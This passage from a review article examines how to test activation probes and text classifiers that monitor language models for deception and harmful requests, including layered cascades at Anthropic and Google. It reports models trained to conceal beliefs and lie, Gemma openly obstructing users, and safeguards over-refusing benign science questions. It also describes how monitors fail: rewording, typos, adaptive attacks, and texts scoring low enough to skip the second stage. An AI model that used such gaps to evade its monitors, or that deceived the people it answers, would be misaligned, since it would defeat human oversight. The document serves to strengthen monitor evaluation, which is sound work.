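The new probe's training data combined simple facts with questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. For those questions, the true answer violates the instruction, so following instructions no longer predicts truth. Like Kumar's remedy for a different cue, this makes an irrelevant feature vary independently of the label. The perfect score on the bracket test isn't surprising, since the researchers designed the training data for that test. The 0.976 with matched prompts is better evidence, because the training data contained none of the 15 characters.

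A probe that passes these tests may still have other weaknesses. On Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other misleading cues probably remain to be found.

### When the model has learned to lie in training

A deployed model that lies for its own reasons won't have a system prompt telling it to lie. To get closer to that case, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something. Some assume the user is a woman, write this in their private reasoning, and then deny the assumption when asked. The researchers didn't train the models to evade any detector.

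The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but its threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, was poorly placed for these models. Did-You-Lie's balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers used a system prompt instead of training to make a model conceal the user's gender, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, no better than guessing, although its AUROC was 0.68. The new kind of lie was therefore enough to make it fail, even without the training. Did-You-Lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so its drop on the trained model probably came from the training, which may have changed the activations the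 probe depends on.

More varied training data didn't reliably help. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on a broader set of instruction pairs from another research group, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. Variety seems to help most when it breaks a specific link between the label and an irrelevant cue, as in the work of Kumar and of von Klinski and colleagues.

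### Persona coordinates

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) tests restricting what a probe can learn instead of expanding its training data. It starts from the idea that a model produces text by simulating a character, so deceptive characters might share features across datasets.

Researchers asked a model to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. Every character answered the same ten questions about what to disclose. The researchers averaged each character's activations over its answers to get one vector per character, then found the main directions in which these vectors differ. Each activation can then be described by its position along the top three directions, which takes three numbers instead of thousands. A probe trained on so few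 numbers has few opportunities to learn a dataset's peculiarities.

The first direction cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the ordinary assistant was close to the honest group. Mahadik and Skapars then trained and tested probes on every pairing of five deception datasets, and did the same for five datasets on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Probes on persona coordinates usually did better than probes on full activations when the training and test datasets differed, especially where the full-activation probe transferred badly. Some did worse when trained and tested on the same dataset, presumably because the three coordinates leave out useful information.

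The idea is promising, but the evidence is limited. The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, with some replication on Llama 3 8B, and the test sets contained between 22 and 201 examples. The characters also come from prompts, so a direction that separates models told to act as spin doctors from models told to act as whistleblowers may reflect the instruction more than any deception in the answers. Comparing true and false answers under the same prompt, as von Klinski and colleagues did, would help settle this, but Mahadik and Skapars didn't run that test.

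### Can researchers label strategic deception at all?

All these tests depend on labels, because a miss rate is meaningless if nobody knows which answers are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

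Deceptive behaviour doesn't have to be strategic. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe, but a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned only that whining works. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the dog. To test this, researchers would have to vary what the model knows about the user's beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes.

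Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model intends to deceive. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who has to reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would send such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may therefore not have intended to mislead anyone.

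A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it largely kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. But in the MASK scenarios, the same request almost always made it drop its character. If Gemini believes it is Qwen, then saying so isn't a lie, even though it contradicts what the model says elsewhere.

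Errors in existing datasets make the problem worse. One test in *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of lie-detection datasets, consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects and counts certain wrong answers as lies told to prevent harm. When Cooney and colleagues had another model review the answers from Llama-3.3-70B, its judgments differed from 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. Smith and colleagues found that in an earlier version of this test, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then wrote openly that it was trying to obstruct the user, which makes these answers doubtful examples of deception. Mahadik and Skapars used this test as one of their five deception datasets.

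One way around the problem is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its motive. Von Klinski and colleagues take roughly this approach because a false claim can harm a user even if the model is only role-playing. This makes labelling easier when the facts are simple and the model normally gets them right. But Smith and colleagues point out that researchers still have to decide what the model believes in that context and whether a line in a role-play counts as a false claim.

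Cooney and colleagues tried to establish what the model believed by reading its reasoning. They kept only answers where the reasoning showed that the model knew what it was denying, then looked for the same belief in unrelated tasks, such as a French translation in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Models trained to assume a gender acted on that assumption in 60% of such cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B.

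This evidence is stronger than that from most earlier tests, but it is circular, as the researchers acknowledge. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test set can include only lies that some method has already exposed. It also favours detectors that use the same evidence. A language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models, higher than either activation probe, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning. Such a test set would exclude any model that deceives without writing down its intentions, which is the case where developers most want an activation monitor.

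## How can a test show that a text has evaded a monitor?

Even when everyone accepts the labels, a test can overstate how many evasions rewording causes. Suppose a researcher rewords 100 harmful requests, and 40 of the new versions score below the monitor's threshold. If the model refuses 15 of those 40, only 25 are evasions. If 10 of those 25 also scored below the threshold in their original wording, the rewording explains only 15 of the evasions. To measure this, the researcher has to run both versions of every request and let the monitor record scores without blocking anything, because a blocked request has no answer to check.

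### Checking that the behaviour is still there

Someone has to judge whether each answer is harmful, without using the monitor's scores or activations. Otherwise a text that fools the monitor may also fool the judge, and the test won't count it as an evasion.

The judge is usually another language model that reads the answer, and some are poor. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task found 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it called harmful were harmful. Three general chat models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. A test that used the worst of them would miss 94 of every 100 evasions and make the monitor look far better than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adds that judges become less reliable on jailbreaks and on answers from unfamiliar models, so people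 should label a sample of answers from the test itself.

Whether a missed prompt counts as an evasion also depends on the standard of harm. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals on twelve families of published jailbreaks. They read 40 answers that an automated measure had counted as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard, which required harm that someone could act on. They therefore report how many attack prompts each detector flags and make no claim about harm prevented, so the misses in their results can't be counted as evasions.

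It is also not enough to check that a reworded request means the same thing, because the model may answer it differently. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) studied ordinary typing errors, from a few per message to one in every second word. A separate language model compared the answers to clean and misspelt prompts. It rated the tested models as having understood the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs, but as having given substantially the same answer in only 76.6%. In 27 of the 294 harmful pairs, the errors changed whether the model refused, and 15 of those changes were from refusal to compliance.

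### Fixing the threshold before counting misses

The threshold has to be set on benign texts that are not used elsewhere in the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tests detectors of malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's input, sets the 1% threshold on the same benign texts that it uses for evaluation. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since a developer would have to choose the threshold in advance.

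Setting the threshold on different texts from the same source as the training data isn't enough either. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe partly on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, and then used 200 other Dolly prompts to set a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate. The probe flagged between 12.4% and 19.8% of benign prompts from real users, depending on the model. When the researchers reset the threshold using real user prompts, the average share of attacks caught fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2, and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. Much of the original detection rate had depended on a threshold that also flagged too many benign user prompts, which the test on Dolly didn't reveal.

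The miss rate at a fixed threshold can reveal failures that barely change the AUROC. The typing errors lowered the AUROC of David and colleagues' probe only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, they raised the miss rate from 2.6% to 14.6%. The errors damaged the part of the ranking that determines the miss rate at a strict threshold, although almost all of the ranking was intact.

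Tehabsim and colleagues found more extreme cases. One of their detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-3, it had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold intended to flag 5% of benign prompts. This can happen when most benign prompts score below the attacks but a few score above nearly all the attacks.

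Results at a single threshold can also be misleading. For the same family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. The attacks had almost identical scores, so a small change in the threshold caught them all. A good report therefore gives miss rates at several low false-positive rates, separately for each kind of attack.

### Comparing with a classifier that sees only the words

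Comparing a probe with a classifier trained on word counts shows how much of the probe's performance depends on activations. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that such a classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of a sycophancy probe on Gemma, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama. The small gap on Gemma is weak evidence that the probe detects anything beyond wording.

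*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports a clearer result for probes that use a safety classifier's internal state to find the classifier's own mistakes. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. A text-only control caught 7% to 56%, and was at least 21.6 percentage points below the probes in every combination.

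A comparison between an activation-based monitor and a text classifier is fair only if both are trained on the same examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A researcher who trained the text classifier on too few examples could mistake its lower score for evidence that the activations contain extra information.

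The word-count classifier is also a useful control after the requests are reworded. If it and the probe start missing the same requests, the probe probably relied on vocabulary that the rewording removed. If only the word-count classifier fails, the probe was using something the rewording didn't remove.

### Refitting the probe

When a probe fails on new text, a researcher can train a new one on part of that text and test it on the rest. If the new probe works, the activations still contain the information that the first probe failed to detect.

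David and colleagues partly repaired their probe in this way. Training on texts with random typing errors reduced the loss of recall from 12 percentage points to 3.7. Retraining the probe at the end of a short fixed text added after the user's message reduced the loss to 0.6 points. Most of the information had therefore survived the errors but was harder to find at the token the first probe read.

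*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* makes this comparison on a larger scale, with probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Its score measures how well a probe ranks answers by how reliable they seem, so that discarding the lowest-ranked ones leaves mostly correct answers. The score is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The training set always has 1,800 examples, but their sources become less like the test data from one setting to the next. The table gives the scores of one probe, a small neural network that uses a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets with short answers (about 2 words) and three with long ones (about 38 words).

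| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The first row shows the refitted probe. On long answers, probes trained on other datasets performed close to chance, but the refitted probe, trained on data from the same dataset, was clearly better. The activations therefore still contained the information in a different form. The signal was weak, since even the refitted probe's ranking was only a third of the way from random to perfect.

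After a shift, a much simpler measure, the probability that the model gave to its own answer, scored 0.57 on short answers without any training. Only the refitted probe scored higher. On long answers, the simpler measure scored −0.01, slightly worse than guessing.

Other studies also find that correctness probes do worse on new datasets, but the size of the drop varies widely. *U-Space* (2026) reports that trained probes lost 9.8 to 22.1 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) when moved to another benchmark. A simpler classifier, based on the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect answers, lost only 1.4 to 4.1 points. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common label. On other datasets, probes kept 81% of this advantage for a Llama model, but for a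 Gemma model they did worse on average than the constant guess. A researcher therefore has to run the comparison on the model in question.

A refitted probe can also score well for the wrong reason. If the new data consists of reworded attacks and ordinary benign requests, the probe may learn to recognise the rewording instead of the harm. Its high score would then be weak evidence that the old information survived. The researcher can reduce this risk by rewording the benign requests in the same way, and by training a word-count classifier on the same data as a control.

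### When the measure of correctness changes the verdict

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* mainly uses AlignScore, an automated measure of whether an answer agrees factually with a reference answer. The researchers repeated parts of the evaluation with GPT-5 as the judge. On PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long answers, the refitted probe scored 0.39 by AlignScore and 0.36 by GPT-5. The probe trained on nine other datasets scored 0.04 by AlignScore, far below the refitted probe, but 0.32 by GPT-5, only slightly below it.

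GPT-5 didn't always give higher scores than AlignScore. When the training data came only from several summarisation datasets, the PubmedQA score was 0.19 by AlignScore and 0.06 by GPT-5. The choice of measure also matters in training. A probe trained on GPT-5's judgments of PubmedQA answers scored 0.69 when GPT-5 also judged the test answers, but −0.08 when AlignScore was used instead.

One reason may be that AlignScore gave low scores to PubmedQA answers that said only yes or no, so a probe could partly predict the score from whether the model elaborated. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the correctness measure and the uncertainty score both depend on an answer's length, so the probe is rewarded for predicting length.

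The researchers also compared both measures with one author's preferences on 50 pairs of answers per dataset. They scored each measure by the share of pairs on which it agreed with the author minus the share on which it disagreed. On short science answers, AlignScore scored 0.84 and GPT-5 scored 0.80. On XSum, a news summarisation dataset, AlignScore scored 0.32 and GPT-5 scored 0.52, with wide and overlapping uncertainty ranges. The apparent collapse of probes on long answers is therefore partly due to the difficulty of measuring correctness there. A test of deception or harmfulness probes can have the same problem if nobody checks its labels.

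### Holding out whole sources

Researchers often shuffle all their texts and set aside a random fifth for testing. The test texts then come from the same datasets as the training texts, so a probe can do well by recognising the dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 when the test texts came from datasets absent from training. Across four models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

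The data made this shortcut easy, because eleven of the seventeen test datasets each contained only harmful or only benign texts. A separate linear classifier could identify which dataset a text came from 89.1% of the time, using the same activations. The shortcut extended beyond the single-class datasets, since accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed the two classes.

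An average over sources can hide large differences. One dataset of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs was left out of training for every probe. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in this dataset, while the probe on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 caught none. The mixture of texts also affects the average. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a text detector wrongly flagged 19.9% of original benign records but only 3.2% of those with a wrapper around them. Adding more wrapped benign records would lower its overall false-positive rate of 11.7%, even with the same detector.

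### How many texts does a test need?

A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on 100 benign texts is imprecise, because only one text scores above it. Suppose the developer sets it just above the second-highest score. A new benign text is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top two and is flagged is 2/101, or about 2%. The true false-positive rate is therefore about twice the target on average. In 95% of such samples, it lies between 0.24% and 5.4%. With 1,000 benign texts and ten above the threshold, the range narrows to 0.55–1.8%.

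The same problem affects the harmful texts. If a monitor has a true miss rate $p$ and the attacks are independent, the chance that it catches all of $n$ attacks is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a monitor misses a fraction $p$ of attacks, the probability that it catches all of $n$ independent attacks is $(1-p)^n$, which is 4.8% for $p$ = 3% and $n$ = 100. A perfect result on 100 attacks is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence. With no misses in $n$ attacks, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks without a miss.

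Attacks in public collections are seldom independent. Tehabsim and colleagues found that one released family consisted of a single request with small variations. MTK caught one of 500 such prompts on Llama-3 and all 500 on Mistral. Because nearly all the variants gave the same result on each model, testing 500 provided little more evidence than testing one. They also built a new set with 850 different requests and found similar detection rates, so the shared construction mattered more than the request.

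Random choices in building a detector can have an equally large effect. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 random seeds, which affect the stored prompts, the test sample and part of the detector. On Mistral, MTK caught between 0% and 100% of that family, depending on the seed. The seed in the released software had the best average AUROC of the 50 for Llama-3 and Mistral. They don't speculate about why, but a test that reports several runs doesn't depend on the choice of a single seed.

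### When harm is rare

Suppose a monitor processes a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it correctly flags 90 exchanges and wrongly flags 9,999. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful, the recall is $r$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

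The same monitor gets a very different result on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign texts, where 98.9% of its flags are correct. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also uses a balanced set, but it reports AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate, neither of which depends on the proportion of harmful texts. A developer still has to estimate how common harmful texts are in real traffic to know how many flags will be false.

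For half the flags in the example to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one benign exchange in 11,000. Confirming that rate would require about 33,000 benign texts with no false alarms, and few of the studies described so far have a benign test set that large. Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what a flag does. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that even a modest false-positive rate can make a safeguard unusable if it blocks legitimate prompts. A false alarm does less damage if it only triggers a second check.

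### Fixed collections and adaptive tests

Most results so far come from static tests, which run a monitor on a fixed list of texts. For jailbreaks, the list usually contains attacks that worked on some earlier model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of tests on its own models, begins with a static test. The researchers developed attack texts against a model without a defence, then measured how often the same texts worked with the defence in place.

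A test that reuses old attacks from public collections tends to overstate security because nobody chose those texts for their effect on the monitor being tested. The monitor's blind spots may be small, and old attacks hit them only by chance. The monitor's developers may also have trained it on the same collections or similar ones.

A persistent person is also more likely to get a text past the monitor than the average miss rate suggests. If a monitor misses 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one miss is 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. Repeating an identical request wouldn't raise the chance in this way, because the monitor normally gives it the same score. But someone who varies the text and learns from the results could do better than independent attempts would.

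An adaptive test lets the testers respond to the defence. They should state what they know about the monitor, what feedback they get and how many attempts they have. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, the non-adaptive attacker uses a fixed web page, while the adaptive one has up to ten rounds of queries and sees the defended agent's responses. The study develops attacks separately for each defence. Adaptive and static tests both need an independent judge and a threshold fixed beforehand.

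Static and adaptive tests can give very different results. *When Benchmarks Lie* cites work in which adaptive attackers got past twelve published defences, and notes that its own held-out datasets don't test for adaptive attacks. Static tests remain useful for finding failures, because a monitor that misses old, public attacks is unlikely to stop new ones, but a low miss rate in a static test is much less informative. Even an adaptive test that finds no evasion shows only that the testers did not succeed with the knowledge and number of attempts they had.

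## Does it help to combine a probe with a classifier that reads the text?

A probe and a text classifier together catch more harmful requests than either alone if they tend to miss different ones. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful requests, and a developer blocks any request that either flags. If the misses are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both, but if both miss the same requests, 10% still get through.

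Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, the share of harmful texts that get past both is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If a probe and a text classifier each miss 10% of harmful inputs, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then both miss 5.5% of harmful inputs, so the classifier catches nearly half of those the probe misses.

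Flagging a request when either detector flags it also increases false alarms. If each detector independently flags 1% of benign requests, together they flag about 2%. A developer could instead require both to flag a request, which reduces false alarms, but then a harmful text needs to get past only one of them. Adding the two scores is a compromise, because a high score from one detector can outweigh a mildly low score from the other.

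A probe and a text classifier might miss the same texts, since a model computes its activations from the text. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a probe therefore adds no information beyond the text, and that an ideal classifier with the same text could do at least as well. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal. They are often much smaller than the model they protect, whereas a probe uses the larger model's processing with almost no extra compute.

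### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented combination comes from Anthropic, where Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each token, they joined the activations from all layers into one vector and fitted a weight to every component. They also made two changes to the usual training procedure.

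One change is to average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens. This prevents a single token with an odd activation from stopping a reply, while harmful content should raise the score for many tokens in a row. In use, the monitor keeps a running average instead, so that it has to store only one number rather than the last 16 scores.

The other change gives more weight in training to the tokens that look most suspicious. If $\bar{s}_t$ is the smoothed score at token $t$, and $L_t$ is the logistic regression loss there, the loss for the whole exchange is

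$$\sum_t w_t L_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{s}_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar{s}_j}}$$

This weighting solves the problem of harmful exchanges that begin harmlessly. Suppose an exchange labelled harmful has 100 harmless opening tokens with a smoothed score of −4, followed by 20 harmful tokens at +3. With equal weights, the loss would be 3.36, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the opening's scores up. With the weights above, the opening gets less than 0.5% of the total weight and the loss is 0.07, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with little penalty.

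In a harmless exchange, a high-scoring passage gets most of the weight, so training penalises it heavily. This suits an answer monitor because one false alarm is enough to cut off a reply.

The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to get information about such weapons. The training data included no exchanges from those people. The researchers set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and every version with fewer layers did worse. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting let more attacks succeed, and removing both had the largest effect. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens also did worse.

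The probe did better than an extra-small text classifier and almost as well as a small one, which the researchers had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But with thresholds set to give equal refusal rates on WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. Legitimate questions about chemistry and biology are the benign requests most likely to resemble harmful ones. If the researchers had set the thresholds on scientific questions instead, the probe would have needed a stricter threshold and would have missed more attacks.

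### Evidence from several layers

Other work in 2026 supports using more than one layer. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, compared harmfulness probes on nine models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, using seven sets of prompts. In one of their designs, a separate linear probe scores each layer $\ell$, and a logistic regression combines the scores:

$$s = \sum_\ell a_\ell\,(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell) + b$$

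Like Anthropic's probe, this design takes a weighted sum of the activations from all layers, but its last training step can change only one number per layer. A second design scores each layer's activation by its position along the line between the average harmful and average harmless activations. Geometry-Lite itself uses 39 summaries of the layer scores, such as the share of layers whose score falls on the harmful side.

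| Method | AUROC on familiar datasets | Recall at 3% false positives | AUROC on datasets absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 56.4% | 0.842 |
| All layers, difference of averages | 0.911 | 46.6% | 0.889 |
| All layers, linear probes | 0.954 | 64.1% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 64.3% | 0.898 |

On familiar datasets, extra layers barely improve the AUROC, but they raise recall at a strict threshold by about eight percentage points. The difference of averages does worse than one well-chosen layer, so using many layers doesn't help if the score at each layer is poor.

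On unfamiliar datasets, all three designs beat the single layer. One likely reason is that they don't depend on choosing the right layer in advance, which seems to have mattered greatly for Kumar's deception probes when the speaking style changed. The benefit varies by dataset and was small on BeaverTails prompts, where the single layer had an AUROC of 0.754 and the best of the three designs reached 0.767.

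A developer who can probe only one layer has to search for the best one. In a truthfulness test on seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found the best layer between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. A less demanding alternative to probing every layer in full is to keep only the most heavily weighted components of each layer. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses this method to detect harmful behaviour by AI agents. Kramár and colleagues use a single layer for their Gemini probes and say they did not test probes on every layer.

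### Do the probe and the classifier miss different texts?

Cunningham and colleagues ranked the stored attacks by each detector's score and compared the rankings. The rankings from the probe and the small text classifier were less alike than those from the two text classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of any pair, well below that of either detector alone. Combining the two text classifiers took more compute and helped only a little.

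The researchers tuned the mixing weight for each pair on the same exchanges they used to report results, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it would on new data. This probably doesn't explain the advantage of adding the probe, since equal weights worked nearly as well as the tuned ones.

The comparison is also harder to interpret because of where the attacks came from. They were probably written by people trying to get past text classifiers, since every system the researchers had tested this way before adding the probe relied on them. Such a collection would contain many texts that fool text classifiers and few written to fool a probe, so the probe's and classifier's errors would look more independent than they might be against an attacker who knows about both.

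The probe also used a larger model than either text classifier did. Its errors may differ from theirs because Claude Sonnet 4 understands the text better than Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than because activations contain information that a text classifier can't learn. A text classifier based on Sonnet 4 would be a fairer comparison but much more expensive. The reason the errors differ may not matter to a developer who wants cheap protection.

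Even detectors with nothing in common can also make correlated errors, because some requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose two detectors each miss 2% of the easier half of harmful requests and 38% of the harder half, so that each misses 20% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each half, 7.2% of harmful requests get past both, compared with 4% if their misses were independent overall. The correlation between their misses is 0.2.

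Alotaibi and Ahmed found a strong effect of this kind in a study of seven safeguards, including two probes and a text classifier, mainly on an older model, Vicuna-7B. They tested each safeguard separately, with prompts written against it, and recorded which of 100 harmful requests led to a harmful answer. Among the safeguards other than the text classifier, which blocked nearly everything, correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two independent runs against the model with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Accounting for how readily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation.

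A raw correlation between a probe and a classifier is therefore not very informative by itself. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison is more useful because all their detectors scored the same exchanges, so differences in difficulty affected every pair of detectors.

Combining safeguards can also increase false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack, which blocked a request if any safeguard flagged it, refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% predicted from the safeguards' separate results.

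Combining a probe with a text-based monitor still leaves the problem of choosing a threshold. Gao's combined monitors had an AUROC of 0.957 for detecting high-stakes inputs and 0.935 for predicting refusals. At thresholds intended to allow 5% false positives, they caught only 64% of the high-stakes inputs and 72% of the refusals. In a test with AI agents, a combined monitor raised false alarms in 20% of tasks instead of the intended 10%.

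The most direct measure of a probe's value is how much a text monitor improves when it also gets the probe's scores. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this measure and notes that several studies found less benefit than hoped from access to a model's internals when the transcript already contains enough information to determine the answer. A probe that performs well alone may therefore add little to a good text classifier.

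### Anthropic's production cascade

Running both detectors on every exchange would lose most of the probe's compute savings. Anthropic instead uses a cascade, in which a lightweight monitor scores all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more compute.

An earlier version of the cascade used text classifiers at both stages. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average exchange took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier. The first stage accounted for 77% of that. A probe at the first stage uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the average to about 0.055, an eighth of what it was.

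The probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing. As long as the score stays below a threshold, the reply continues without any further check. If the score goes above it, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 judges the exchange, and the system computes

$$s_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,s_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,s_{\text{classifier}}$$

The classifier can therefore override the probe. If the probe's score is +2 and the classifier's is −6, the final score is −1.6. If the classifier's score is +3 instead, the final score is 2.45.

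The researchers ran this system alongside real traffic in December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 would reach the text classifier and 500 would be refused, so the second stage clears more than 99% of the cases it receives. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so 0.05% is not the false-positive rate.

The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for Anthropic's original system. But the cascade with two text classifiers refused only 0.036% of its traffic, although this was measured at a different time. The probe's advantages in production are therefore its lower cost and the greater robustness the researchers report from tests with human attackers, rather than fewer refusals.

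The overall refusal rate is also a poor measure of how often the system refuses scientists, because they send a small share of all queries. If 1% of traffic were legitimate questions about chemistry and biology, refusing 2% of them would add only 0.02 percentage points to the total. The text classifier can correct some of the probe's false alarms on such questions, but the probe still contributes more than half of the final score.

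### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues combine their rolling attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompt to classify the user's request. They set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats a request as benign if it scores below the lower threshold and as an attack if it scores above the upper one. Gemini's verdict replaces the probe's only when the score falls between the two, where the probe is uncertain.

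To find the best thresholds, the researchers start by sending every request to the language model. They then let the probe decide some requests instead, starting with those it scores highest and lowest and working inward. At each step, they choose the end of the score range that adds less error per language-model call avoided. This can even reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

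The cascade's error was lowest when it sent about 8% of requests to the language model (one appendix also gives the figure as 3%). On the weighted error measure, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, the probe alone scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 2.04%. The cascade had a lower error than either, and it could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost.

These gains are uncertain because the error bars are wide and most of them overlap. The researchers also used the test results to choose the best operating point. This favours the cascade slightly, though they consider it harmless because they varied only one quantity.

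### Texts that never reach the second stage

In both cascades, a text can evade detection by scoring low enough on the probe, because it then never reaches the second detector. Suppose Anthropic's probe sent everything scoring above −1 to the classifier, and the system refused anything with a final score above +1. A harmful exchange that scores −3 on the probe and would score +8 on the classifier would have a combined score of 1.95, enough for a refusal. But the classifier never runs, so the exchange goes through. The miss rate of the whole system can't be lower than the share of harmful texts that the first stage clears, however good the second stage is.

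A second stage allows the probe to use a lower, more cautious threshold. If refusals were limited to 0.05% of traffic, a probe working alone could flag only that much, whereas Anthropic's probe can send 5.5% to the second stage. If benign scores follow a bell curve, this lowers the threshold from 3.3 to 1.6 standard deviations above their average. If harmful scores have the same spread and average 3.5 standard deviations above the benign average, the share the probe misses falls from 42% to 3%. The second stage may miss some of the remaining 97%, and independent errors between the stages help only with these misses.

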